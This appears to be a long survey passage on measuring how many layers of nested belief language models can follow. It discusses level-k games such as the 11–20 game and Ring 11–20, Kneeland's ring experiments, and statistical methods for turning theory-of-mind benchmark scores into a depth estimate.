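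A test of depth would need asymmetric puzzles from several rounds, with equally large tables and similar numbers of worlds. Gabay and colleagues left out rounds 1 and 2 because the reasoning there is shallow, but that would make them good controls. If a model handled those rounds well and then failed in round 3, the table alone would not explain the failure. The tester could also use Arthaud and Rinard's logic to work out what a shallower agent should answer, and keep only the puzzles where that agent would have to say "I don't know".

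## Games in which each depth gives a different choice

A muddy child can only answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", so reasoners of very different depths often give the same answer. If the answer is a number, each depth can give a different one. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game that works this way in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 shekels extra.

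Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the opponent, and a level-k player makes the best reply to an opponent they assume is at level k − 1. In this game, a level-k player asks for 20 − k, down to 11 at level 9.

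Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, and 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, the choices of levels 3, 2 and 1. Another 20% asked for 16 or less, but many of them said they were guessing, and only one described four steps of reasoning. Students still rarely went past level 3 in a version where every number below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, so avoiding a smaller guaranteed payment was not the only reason they stopped there.

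### Levels and layers of belief

Arad and Rubinstein match each level to a sentence. Level 1 is "I think that he is doing something", and level 2 is "I think that he thinks that I am doing something". Level k therefore has k layers of belief including the player's own thought, or k − 1 without it.

But a player's choice doesn't show how many of these layers the player went through. Ann might ask for 17 because she has a hunch that Ben will ask for 18, which takes one layer. Or she might be able to follow ten layers but ask for 18 because she thinks Ben will stop at 19. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, point out that "level-k" can mean either a cap on someone's reasoning or a belief that the opponent reasons less. Arad and Rubinstein favour the second explanation for their students. For a language model, the cap might also come from its computing budget or context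 length, as *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues.

*Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) raises a more formal objection. It considers how far a player expects others to be rational, where a rational player makes the best reply to what they believe. In the 11–20 game, every number is the best reply to some other number. (The best reply to 11 is 20, because nobody can ask for 10.) Ann can therefore justify any request while believing that Ben is rational, that he believes she is, and so on forever, so her choice sets no upper limit on this kind of reasoning.

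The measured level also depends on the prompt. In a guessing game in *K-Level Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4's average first guess corresponded to a depth of 0.25 with a plain prompt and 1.89 with a method that made it work through its opponents' reasoning. A tester can avoid much of the ambiguity by telling the model its opponent's level, so that only one choice is right.

### A different choice at every level

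Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, set out a condition that any such game should meet. Let a^(k) be the choice of a level-k player. The game distinguishes levels up to K if

a^(i) ≠ a^(j) whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K.

If two levels make the same choice, an observer cannot tell them apart. In a game with a finite number of choices, some level must eventually repeat an earlier level's choice, so there is a greatest depth the game can test. In the original 11–20 game, levels 0 to 9 each ask for a different number, but level 10 asks for 20, the same as level 0.

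Zhang and Sarkar give an example of a game in which different depths can give the same choice. They simplify a negotiation task from *K-Level Reasoning* to one round of simultaneous claims. Suppose there are three books and two hats, and both players value every item. Each player gets what they claim unless the two claims together exceed the items available, in which case neither gets anything. A level-0 player claims two books. The best reply is to claim everything else, so level 1 claims one book and two hats. Level 2's best reply is to claim the other two books, as level 0 did, so higher levels keep alternating between these two claims.

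Their own game, Ring 11–20, puts five players in a circle. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player receives 10 more if their number is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's, and 3 more if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player chooses 20, and a player at any higher level k expects both neighbours to be at level k − 1.

| Level | Expects neighbours to choose | Payoff for 3 less | Payoff for 7 more | Payoff for 20 | Best choice |
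|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | Not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | Not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | Not allowed | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Not allowed | 20 | 15 |

The choices for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level 10 returns to 20. A model that works out the first step or two and then keeps subtracting 3 will fail at level 4, where it will answer 8 instead of 18. The choice at level k is 20 minus the last digit of 3k. At level 7, for example, 3k is 21, so the answer is 19. But a model would probably have to work through several levels to find this formula.

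Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three well-known games, changing the numbers so that a model couldn't repeat a published solution. The adapted games don't have the same check, because a model can get almost every answer by adding or subtracting the same amount k times.

| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70, with 24 extra for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent and 8 extra for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, …, 50 |
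| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, which a tie splits; both players pay their bids | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20; if the demands don't fit, only a strictly lower one pays, at 80% | 20, 19, …, 11, 9 |

### Results with a stated and an inferred level

Four models played all four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct choices were those of levels 1 to 10. Each model had 20 attempts at each level. Zhang and Sarkar left target level 10 out of the ring game's scores because the correct choice at that level, 20, is also level 0's choice.

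In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the other, the prompt didn't mention levels, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. Those choices contained random variation, and the table gives the results for the least random setting.

| Percentage correct (stated / inferred) | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
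| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

With the level stated, three of the models scored above 70% in every game. Sonnet 4.6 did much worse, but from target level 5 on it was usually one level short. If answers one level off also count, it scores between 91% and 100%.

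Zhang and Sarkar traced this error in the models' written reasoning. They used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to extract the series of choices that each model wrote down, such as 70, 68, 66. Sonnet's individual steps were correct, but it took the wrong number of them.

Sonnet's results don't fit a ceiling on depth, because a player who could go no deeper than level 4 would be six levels short at target level 10, and Sonnet was only one short. Its trouble also starts where the wording of the prompts changes. For opponents up to level 3, the prompt describes their reasoning in sentences. From level 4, it gives the level number and the rule that each level replies to the one below. A model that got the first four targets right and was one level short on all the others would score 40% in three of the games and 44% in the ring game, which is close to Sonnet's actual scores. Sonnet may have played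 the level named in the prompt instead of the one above it. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the depth.

The task with an inferred level doesn't require models to work out how deeply an opponent thinks, so the low scores on it don't show that they can't. If an opponent in the modified 11–20 game has mostly asked for 60, the model should ask for 58, whatever the reason for the opponent's habit. This takes one layer of belief, even though Zhang and Sarkar label it target level 6.

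The scoring is a bigger problem, because it counts as correct only the best reply to the opponent's most likely choice, and the opponent often chooses something else. In the Nash demand game, by Zhang and Sarkar's sampling formula, a level-5 opponent demands 15 about 49% of the time, 14 about 25% and 13 about 13%. The "correct" reply of 14 earns 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 earns 8.4. In the auction, a level-5 opponent most often bids 5, but the "correct" bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average and a bid of 7 earns 3.9.

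A model that replied sensibly to the whole history would therefore be one level off in this auction and two levels off in this Nash demand game. The scores fit this rather well. When answers one level off also count as correct, the models score 77.5% to 89.5% in the auction but still no more than 6% in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar also report that at target level 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, when the answer scored as correct was 50. But against those histories, asking for 50 earns only about 68 on average, so 70 was the better choice. The failures in this condition are very weak evidence of a limit on depth.

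Zhang and Sarkar found that models chose correctly more often when their written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about them. DeepSeek v4 Pro did this in 65.7% of trials, scoring 21.4% in those and 10.4% in the rest. These figures combine all four games and all degrees of randomness, so the gap may partly reflect which games prompt such remarks. They also use the same scoring.

### Nested minds or a loop?

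DeepSeek v4 Pro scored between 86.5% and 91% when the level was stated, but without extended thinking it answered only 14.5% of HOPTOM's certified fourth-order questions correctly. It is unclear whether the model can follow nine or ten layers of belief in a game.

Arad and Rubinstein give a good reason to doubt that these games measure how many levels of nested belief a player can follow. A level-3 player doesn't have to understand a sentence about what he thinks she thinks he thinks. He can reason that level 0 will play A, so level 1 will play B, so level 2 will play C, and then reply to C. At each step he needs to remember only the last result, so ten steps take longer than two but need no more memory. A short program could do the same without representing anyone's beliefs. Zhang and Sarkar's prompt even states the procedure for the higher levels.

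People can fail at such games even when they have no other player to reason about. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) describes an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner in which each person played both sides of a guessing game and collected both payoffs. In that experiment, 69% of people missed the best pair of guesses.

Each step in these games stands for somebody's belief, and a model that skips one gets a different number. Few story questions can guarantee that a skipped step will change the answer. A model can legitimately work through the layers one at a time, since the truth rule for K_a K_b K_c p also handles one operator at a time. For opponents up to level 3, the model also has to work out the number of steps from nested sentences.

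The doubt still seems stronger, because the layers in these games are all alike. In the story about the keys, Ann and Ben saw different things, so each change of perspective requires checking again who saw what. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, everyone has the same information and payoffs, so each further layer only repeats the same calculation. The standard muddy children puzzle has the same weakness. A high score shows that a model can repeat a calculation accurately and stop at the right point, but not that it can keep track of nine separate perspectives.

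### Kneeland's ring games

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015), an older experiment with people, made the layers different by giving each player a separate payoff table. In its games, four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's. Everyone can see all the tables. One player has a choice that is best whatever the neighbour does.

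*Identifying high-order rationality*, a blog post about the experiment, includes a table that could belong to Ann, whose payoff depends on Ben's choice.

| Ann's choice | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Ben chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Ben's table makes A his best choice in every case, Ann should choose A. But she would also choose A if she ignored Ben's table and treated his choices as equally likely. To tell these apart, Kneeland's design uses pairs of games that differ only in the table of the player with the obvious choice. If Ben's rows are relabelled so that C is now best for him, Ann should switch to B, while someone who ignores Ben's payoffs has no reason to switch. The third player, whose payoff depends on Ann's choice, must work out what Ann expects Ben to do, and the fourth must reason one level further.

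Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational and 71% also believed that others were rational. 44% also believed that others held this belief, and 22% went one level deeper. These percentages probably underestimate how many people can follow the nesting, because one player may understand another's situation and still doubt that the other will make the best choice.

Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, tested this by looking for people who changed their choices when a distant player's table changed, but who did not make the choices that full confidence in everyone's rationality would require. They concluded that for at least 60% of participants, inability to follow "I think you think" did not explain where reasoning about rationality stopped. But ability does matter for some people. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*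 used ring games in which players move one after another, and found that more than half of the people at levels 2 and 3 could not reason any further.

Chen and colleagues told people that their opponents were fully rational computers, which removed most of the doubt about the other players. People reached higher levels against these computers than against choices that other people had made earlier. This supports stating the opponent's level when testing a model.

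A tester could build a longer ring for language models, give each player a different table, and state that all the other players are perfectly rational. Changing only the most distant player's table would show whether the model takes that player into account. The model could still start with the obvious choice and work back around the ring one player at a time, but it would have to use a different table at each step.

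## Turning answers into a depth estimate

A test of nesting gives a percentage score for each order, but a claim like "this model reasons at depth 3" gives only one number. That number should be the model's effective modal depth, which is the greatest depth at which it answers reliably, under stated test conditions, when shallower reasoning would give a wrong answer. The tester's choice of conditions and of what counts as reliable can change the result from 1 to 5.

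### A procedure and a worked example

1. Fix the prompt, the answer format and the thinking budget before testing.
2. Measure the accuracy p_k at each order k, using questions that require the whole chain.
3. Correct for guessing. If a guesser is right with probability g, the corrected accuracy is c_k = (p_k − g) / (1 − g).
4. Compare the controls of the same nominal order. If the model fails those too, its failure says little about depth.
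5. Apply a threshold t, chosen in advance. The estimate is the largest n for which c_k ≥ t at every order from 1 to n.
6. Report the uncertainty.

Step 5 requires a model to pass every order up to its estimated depth, so failing a lower order limits the estimate even if the model passes a higher one. For example, without a correction for guessing, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass a 40% threshold on HOPTOM's certified third-order questions (42.5%) but not on the second-order ones (33.0%), so its depth would be 1.

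GPT-6 Sol is a good example because it scored highest of the four large models that You and colleagues tested. It answered HOPTOM's certified questions without extended thinking.

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Corrected for guessing (g = 1/6) | 90.4 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 |

The questions have no answer options, but a model that can't work out the answer can still guess a place from the story. HOPTOM's multiple-choice version lists six such places for each question, so 1/6 is a reasonable value for g. The other three models scored between 14.5% and 17.0% at fourth order, about what such guessing would produce.

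GPT-6 Sol has depth 3 with a 50% threshold and depth 1 with a 75% threshold. After the correction, it passes the 50% threshold at third order by only 0.2 points. Passing that threshold means the model is right more often than wrong, which is a weak sense of "reliably". *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) defines reliability much more strictly, by the hardest tasks that a model performs consistently without error. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol's depth here is 0.

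At the 75% threshold, GPT-6 Sol's depth is better reported as "at least 1" than as "1", because its failures may have little to do with keeping perspectives apart. It got only 55.5% of the controls about the narratives right over orders 2 to 5 combined, which is also below 75%. HOPTOM has no order-0 questions, such as where the object really is. Adding some would show how often a model loses track of the plot.

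### Two hundred questions, ten stories

If the 200 questions at each order were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p would be

SE = √(p(1 − p) / 200).

GPT-6 Sol's standard errors are 1.9, 3.4, 3.5, 3.3 and 3.4 percentage points at orders 1 to 5. At third order, its 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 52% to 65%. A model needs an uncorrected score of 58.3% to reach 50% after the correction for guessing, so even this interval leaves open whether GPT-6 Sol passes.

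The real uncertainty is larger, because the questions are not independent. Each order has only ten different problems, each in twenty versions. A model that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand many of the others. Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. If each group contains m questions, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

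1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is 20. You and colleagues don't report scores by prototype, so ρ is unknown, but we can calculate how several values of ρ would affect GPT-6 Sol's third-order score.

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.5 | 52% to 65% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 5.9 | 47% to 70% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 11.3 | 36% to 81% |
| 1 | 10 | 15.6 | 28% to 89% |

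At second order, where the model must reach the same 58.3%, the interval runs from 55% to 69% at ρ = 0 and from 40% to 84% at ρ = 0.5. An estimate of "depth 3" then means roughly that the depth is probably between 1 and 3.

A tester with the individual answers doesn't need to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

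Here s_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average, n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the simple one.

Ten groups are too few even for this formula. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that both simple and clustered intervals missed the true value too often. Programs such as *evalci* (2026) correctly resample whole groups instead of single questions, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling methods also perform poorly on small samples. For grouped questions, they found that a Bayesian model worked when it gave each group its own success rate,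 scattered around the language model's overall rate. For independent questions, they also recommend the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width when a model gets everything right.

Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the answers, but advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) just to reduce noise. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of repetitions can remove more than two thirds of it. The rest comes from which questions are on the test, and only new prototypes can reduce it.

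### Three curves

A threshold turns any set of scores into a depth, even if the model has no particular ceiling. The shape of the scores is a partial check on this. Three simple explanations predict different shapes:

- Sharp cut-off: accuracy has one level up to depth n and a lower level beyond it.
- Equal loss: every layer carries the same independent risk of a mistake, so accuracy at order k is a^k, where a is the first-order accuracy.
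- Mixture with shortcuts: the model gets a share s of the questions right at any depth, and on the rest each further layer multiplies its accuracy by q. This gives s + (a − s)q^(k−1).

The table shows the least-squares fit of each curve. In the second and third curves, *a* is fixed at the observed first-order score. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the fitted and actual scores.

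| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 | – |
| Cut-off after 3 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 11.7 |
| Equal loss, 0.92^k | 92.0 | 84.6 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 25.7 |
| Mixture, s = 0.23, q = 0.63 | 92.0 | 66.5 | 50.4 | 40.3 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| **Mean of four models** | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 | – |
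| Cut-off after 1 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 10.4 |
| Equal loss, 0.735^k | 73.5 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 29.2 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Mixture, s = 0.12, q = 0.61 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 26.0 | 20.5 | 5.2 |

The assumption that a model loses the same share of its accuracy at each layer fits GPT-6 Sol badly. It lost 8% at the first layer, so under this assumption it should still have scored 72% at fourth order, but it scored 32.5%. It evidently loses far more accuracy going from one person's belief to a belief about a belief than it did at the first layer. Fitting the loss to all five scores gives an accuracy of about 0.81^k at order k, with a typical error of 7.4 points, but this predicts only 81% at first order.

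The cut-off is hardly more convincing, because for GPT-6 Sol a cut-off after order 1 fits almost exactly as well as one after order 3. We therefore can't tell from the curve which depth to report.

The mixture fits best, which is unsurprising because it has three adjustable numbers to fit only five scores. It also can't show how common shortcuts are, because for GPT-6 Sol any value of s from 0 to 0.3 gives a typical error of 6.0 or less if q is adjusted to match. It is better to measure s directly by comparing questions that have a known shortcut with questions that don't.

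The four-model mean lies much closer to the equal-loss curve, but this is weak evidence about any single model, because averaging four models with perfectly sharp cut-offs at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would also produce a gradual decline. To find the shape of a model's decline, a tester should fit each model separately.

### Answer options and grading

You and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice version with seven options, always including "I don't know", which was never correct. The comparison covers all 900 questions about the narratives (500 certified questions and 400 controls), so these figures aren't directly comparable with the scores by order.

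| Percentage correct (open / seven options) | All 900 | Certified | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 / 58.3 | 55.4 / 55.6 | 55.5 / 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 / 92.4 | 35.2 / 89.2 | 32.5 / 96.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 / 44.0 | 34.0 / 45.0 | 34.5 / 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 / 30.0 | 34.2 / 33.2 | 38.8 / 26.0 |

With open answers, Claude Opus 5.5 has depth 1 at the 50% threshold. When given answer options, it averaged 89.2% over five orders, with 100 certified questions at each order. To miss the threshold at one order, it would have had to average at least 97% at the other four, so the options probably raise its estimated depth to at least 5. GPT-6 Sol's results hardly change when it is given options.

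Options let a model work by elimination, which probably explains some of the gain. But elimination seems unlikely to explain all 54 points on the certified questions, because the wrong options come from the same story and can include the object's real location and the answers to shallower questions. Grading may also contribute. You et al. don't say how they graded the open answers. A program that looks for an exact phrase would reject "in the cupboard by the door" when the official answer is "kitchen cupboard", and it would most often reject answers from a model that hedges or writes in full sentences. This is a guess, but someone with the answers could check it by marking a hundred of them by hand.

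*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests grading open answers with a second model, which is given the question, the official answer and the response, and decides only whether the two answers match. On a set of mathematics problems, agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.97 for a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.26 for multiple-choice scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chandak and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the right option without the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options. A tester who uses options should therefore first check how often the right one can be picked without the story.

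### Time to think

Asking the models to reason step by step also changes the estimates. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93%, 59%, 56%, 49% and 41% at orders 1 to 5 on the certified questions about the narratives. Its depth at the 50% threshold, corrected for guessing, therefore rises from 1 to 2. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rise from 1 to 2. GPT-6 Sol falls from 3 to 1 because its second-order score of 58% becomes 49.6% after the correction, just below the threshold.

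With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5% on certified fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones, compared with 20.0% and 21.9% without it. (An average of four scores on 100 questions each cannot round to 57.9%, so these figures probably cover the dialogues as well as the narratives.) Correcting for guessing lowers the extended-thinking scores to 52.6% and 49.5%. If the models do at least as well at lower orders, their average reaches depth 4 at the 50% threshold and misses depth 5 by half a point. The models did not all have the same thinking budget. Claude decided how long to think, at a high effort setting, and Gemini used its default.

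Gong, Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), arguing that long deliberation harms this kind of reasoning. On Hi-ToM, the older model GPT-o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest. However, they limited most models to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of output. DeepSeek-R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of these errors may be answers that the limit cut off. Making Qwen3-8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer raised its score from 48% to 71%, which fits this explanation. Testers should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

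Extra software also makes it harder to attribute a depth to the model. Lei et al. had models build each person's view of the story in turn, while a program kept track of the facts, and reached 100% on 400 selected Hi-ToM questions with two models. You et al. tried the same method with other models and report an average of 72.0% on Hi-ToM. In You et al.'s own method, the model only records who learned what, and a program answers the questions. This raised average accuracy on the certified narrative questions to 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth. Because the program handles all the nesting, the resulting depth describes the model and program together, not the model alone.

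### Faulty answer keys

Wrong official answers can look like a limit on the depth a model can follow. In Hi-ToM, 138 questions have two copies with different official answers. None of these are at orders 0 or 1, but there are 35, 48 and 55 at orders 2, 3 and 4, out of 120 questions at each order. Even a perfect reasoner that answers both copies of every question can therefore score at most 100% at orders 0 and 1, and 85%, 80% and 77% at orders 2, 3 and 4.

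Dropping the contradictory questions leaves 120, 120, 85, 72 and 65 questions at the five orders. This helps, but two copies of a question can agree on a wrong answer, and the remaining questions may be the simpler ones. If an event log exists, it is safer to recompute every answer from it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* relabelled parts of fifteen tests on which models had seemed to reach their limit. It found errors in about 5% of one popular set of school mathematics problems, and the relabelling revealed real model mistakes that the bad labels had hidden.

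### Questions a model has practised

The questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in a model's training data. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that training on questions up to third order raised a half-billion-parameter model's fourth-order score from 23.83% to 85.83%. This could be real generalization from three layers to four. But Zhong and colleagues found that one simple rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and a small model may well have learned something like it. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after training small models on a selection of such tests. A high score after such training therefore needs to be confirmed on stories from a different generator.

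Corrected labels can help detect memorized answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applied this check to a test in which models choose the right meaning of a word. A model that had memorized the published answers should score worse on items whose answers were corrected. On 211 such items, GPT-5.5 instead gained 190 correct answers and lost 5, so it had not simply been repeating the old answers.

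Hi-ToM's contradictory official answers provide a similar test for memorization. A model that reasons about the story should usually give the same answer to both copies of a question. If it tends to match each copy's official answer instead, it has almost certainly memorized those answers. The copies' different prompts could also change the model's answers, so a tester should compare the result with how often its answers change on questions whose copies have the same official answer.

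HOPTOM's published scores are fairly safe from this problem, since You and colleagues tested the models before they published the paper.

### What to report with a depth score

For GPT-6 Sol, a usable short version would be: "depth 3 at a 50% threshold and at least 1 at 75%, with open answers and no extended thinking, on ten story patterns, so the first figure could easily be 1 or 2". A full report should also include:

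- the model version, the test date, and any tools or programs that did part of the work
- the exact prompt, answer format, thinking setting and output limit, and the share of unfinished answers
- how the tester graded the answers, and how well a hand-marked sample agreed
- the nominal and effective order of the questions, and whether the respondent counts as a level
- accuracy at every order, including order 0, next to the guessing rate and the matching controls
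- accuracy on questions with no known shortcut
- the threshold, chosen in advance, and the depth that a stricter and a looser one would give
- the number of independent story patterns at each order, and an interval that takes them into account
- who checked the official answers, and how many were wrong
- when the questions became public, and whether the model trained on similar ones
- "at least n" instead of "n" if the model passes the deepest order tested

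## Checking how a model reached its answer

A model that correctly says Ben thinks Ann thinks the keys are in the bowl may have worked out what each of them saw, or it may have named a place from the middle of the story and been right by luck. Better questions make luck less likely, but a score alone can't show how a model reached its answers.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that "the model has theory of mind" can mean either that the model gives the same answers as people or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which is meant to show that an animal recognizes its own reflection, without recognizing itself.

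A model can pass a test of depth without computing as people do, as long as its answer depends on who saw what at every level of nesting. Suppose Ben sees in a mirror that Ann is watching him, and Ann doesn't realize he has noticed. A model that tracks perspectives should change its answer about what Ben thinks Ann thinks, but not about what Ann thinks Ben thinks. Renaming the characters or objects should change only the names in its answers. A model that relies on a shortcut might pass some of these checks, but it is unlikely to pass them all across many new stories.

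Several checks can help, and the more revealing ones tend to cost more.

| Check | What the tester needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the wrong answers | The answers and the event log | Which easier question the model may have answered |
| Change who saw what | Paired versions of each story | Whether the answer depends on what people saw |
| Ask for the beliefs along the way | Extra questions with known answers | Where the chain first goes wrong |
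| Take over part of the work | A program that can do that part | Which part the model does badly |
| Intervene inside the model | The model's weights | Which information produced the answer |

### Sorting the wrong answers

You et al. sorted the errors that two open-weight models made on HOPTOM's certified fourth-order questions. In 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors and 50% of Qwen3-32B's, the wrong answer was the right answer to a shallower chain. For example, a model asked what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks might answer with what Ann thinks Ben thinks. At second order, most wrong answers were instead the last person's own belief.

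A wrong answer that matches a shallower chain looks like reasoning that stopped partway, but some matches could be chance. A fourth-order question has three shallower chains. If their answers all differ, they account for three of the five wrong places listed in HOPTOM's multiple-choice version. A model that picked one of those five at random would match a shallower chain 60% of the time, so Qwen's 50% is no evidence that its reasoning stopped partway, and Gemma's 75% is only modest evidence. The chance rate would be lower in stories that mention more places, so a tester should calculate it for each question.

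The models' scores on questions without a known shortcut are more convincing. Both models got only 10% of these right, compared with about 17% for guessing a place from the story, so they seem biased towards the shallow answers.

### Changing who saw what

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new places as the next word after a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the". Whether the first character was present reliably affected these probabilities in 14 models. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people.

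Trott and colleagues also tested how far the statistics of language explain people's answers. For all 41 models, knowing whether John saw the move helped predict those answers even after accounting for the model's probabilities. The word patterns these models had learned therefore don't fully explain how people do the task. Because this finding is about people, it doesn't settle whether the 14 sensitive models track John's perspective. The models are also fairly small and old, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size.

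The study also found that both people and models were more inclined to choose the old place after "John thinks" than after "John looks for the book in the", whatever John had seen. A fourth-order question contains "thinks" four times, and the answers to HOPTOM's deepest questions are places from early in the story. If the bias grows with each "thinks", which is only a guess, a model could get some of those questions right because of the wording. Asking the same question about a story in which everyone saw every move would expose this.

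Models do much better when they are told explicitly what people can see. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol "sees Anna but not Ben". Changing which painter Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Trott and colleagues tested models from the same family, but their passages left the reader to infer that someone outside the room can't see what happens in it.

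### Asking for the beliefs along the way

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) scores a model on the beliefs it attributes to everyone in a story. In the paper's example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box. But when it has to list everyone's beliefs, it wrongly lists Bob as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should believe that she still thinks it is in the box.

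The test has 895 stories and two stages. A model first lists the relevant facts and beliefs, up to third order, and then labels beliefs by features such as their order, whether they are true, and who has access to the information. The best model reached an F1 score of 61.63% for listing and an accuracy of 85.95% for labelling. Models did worse when they had to infer particular people's beliefs from the facts of a story, and they commonly had difficulty labelling who had access to what information.

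The score for listing is hard to interpret because a story supports many true statements about what people believe, and a model can lose points for choosing different ones from those in the reference list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after Bawatneh and colleagues had compared candidate models with human annotations of 21 other stories. If a story has an event log, the tester can avoid this problem by asking what Ann thinks, what Ann thinks Ben thinks, and so on, because a program can supply the exact answer to each question. The tester should ask these questions in separate conversations from the main question, because answering the easy ones first may help with the hard one, as it probably did for Wilson and colleagues' participants.

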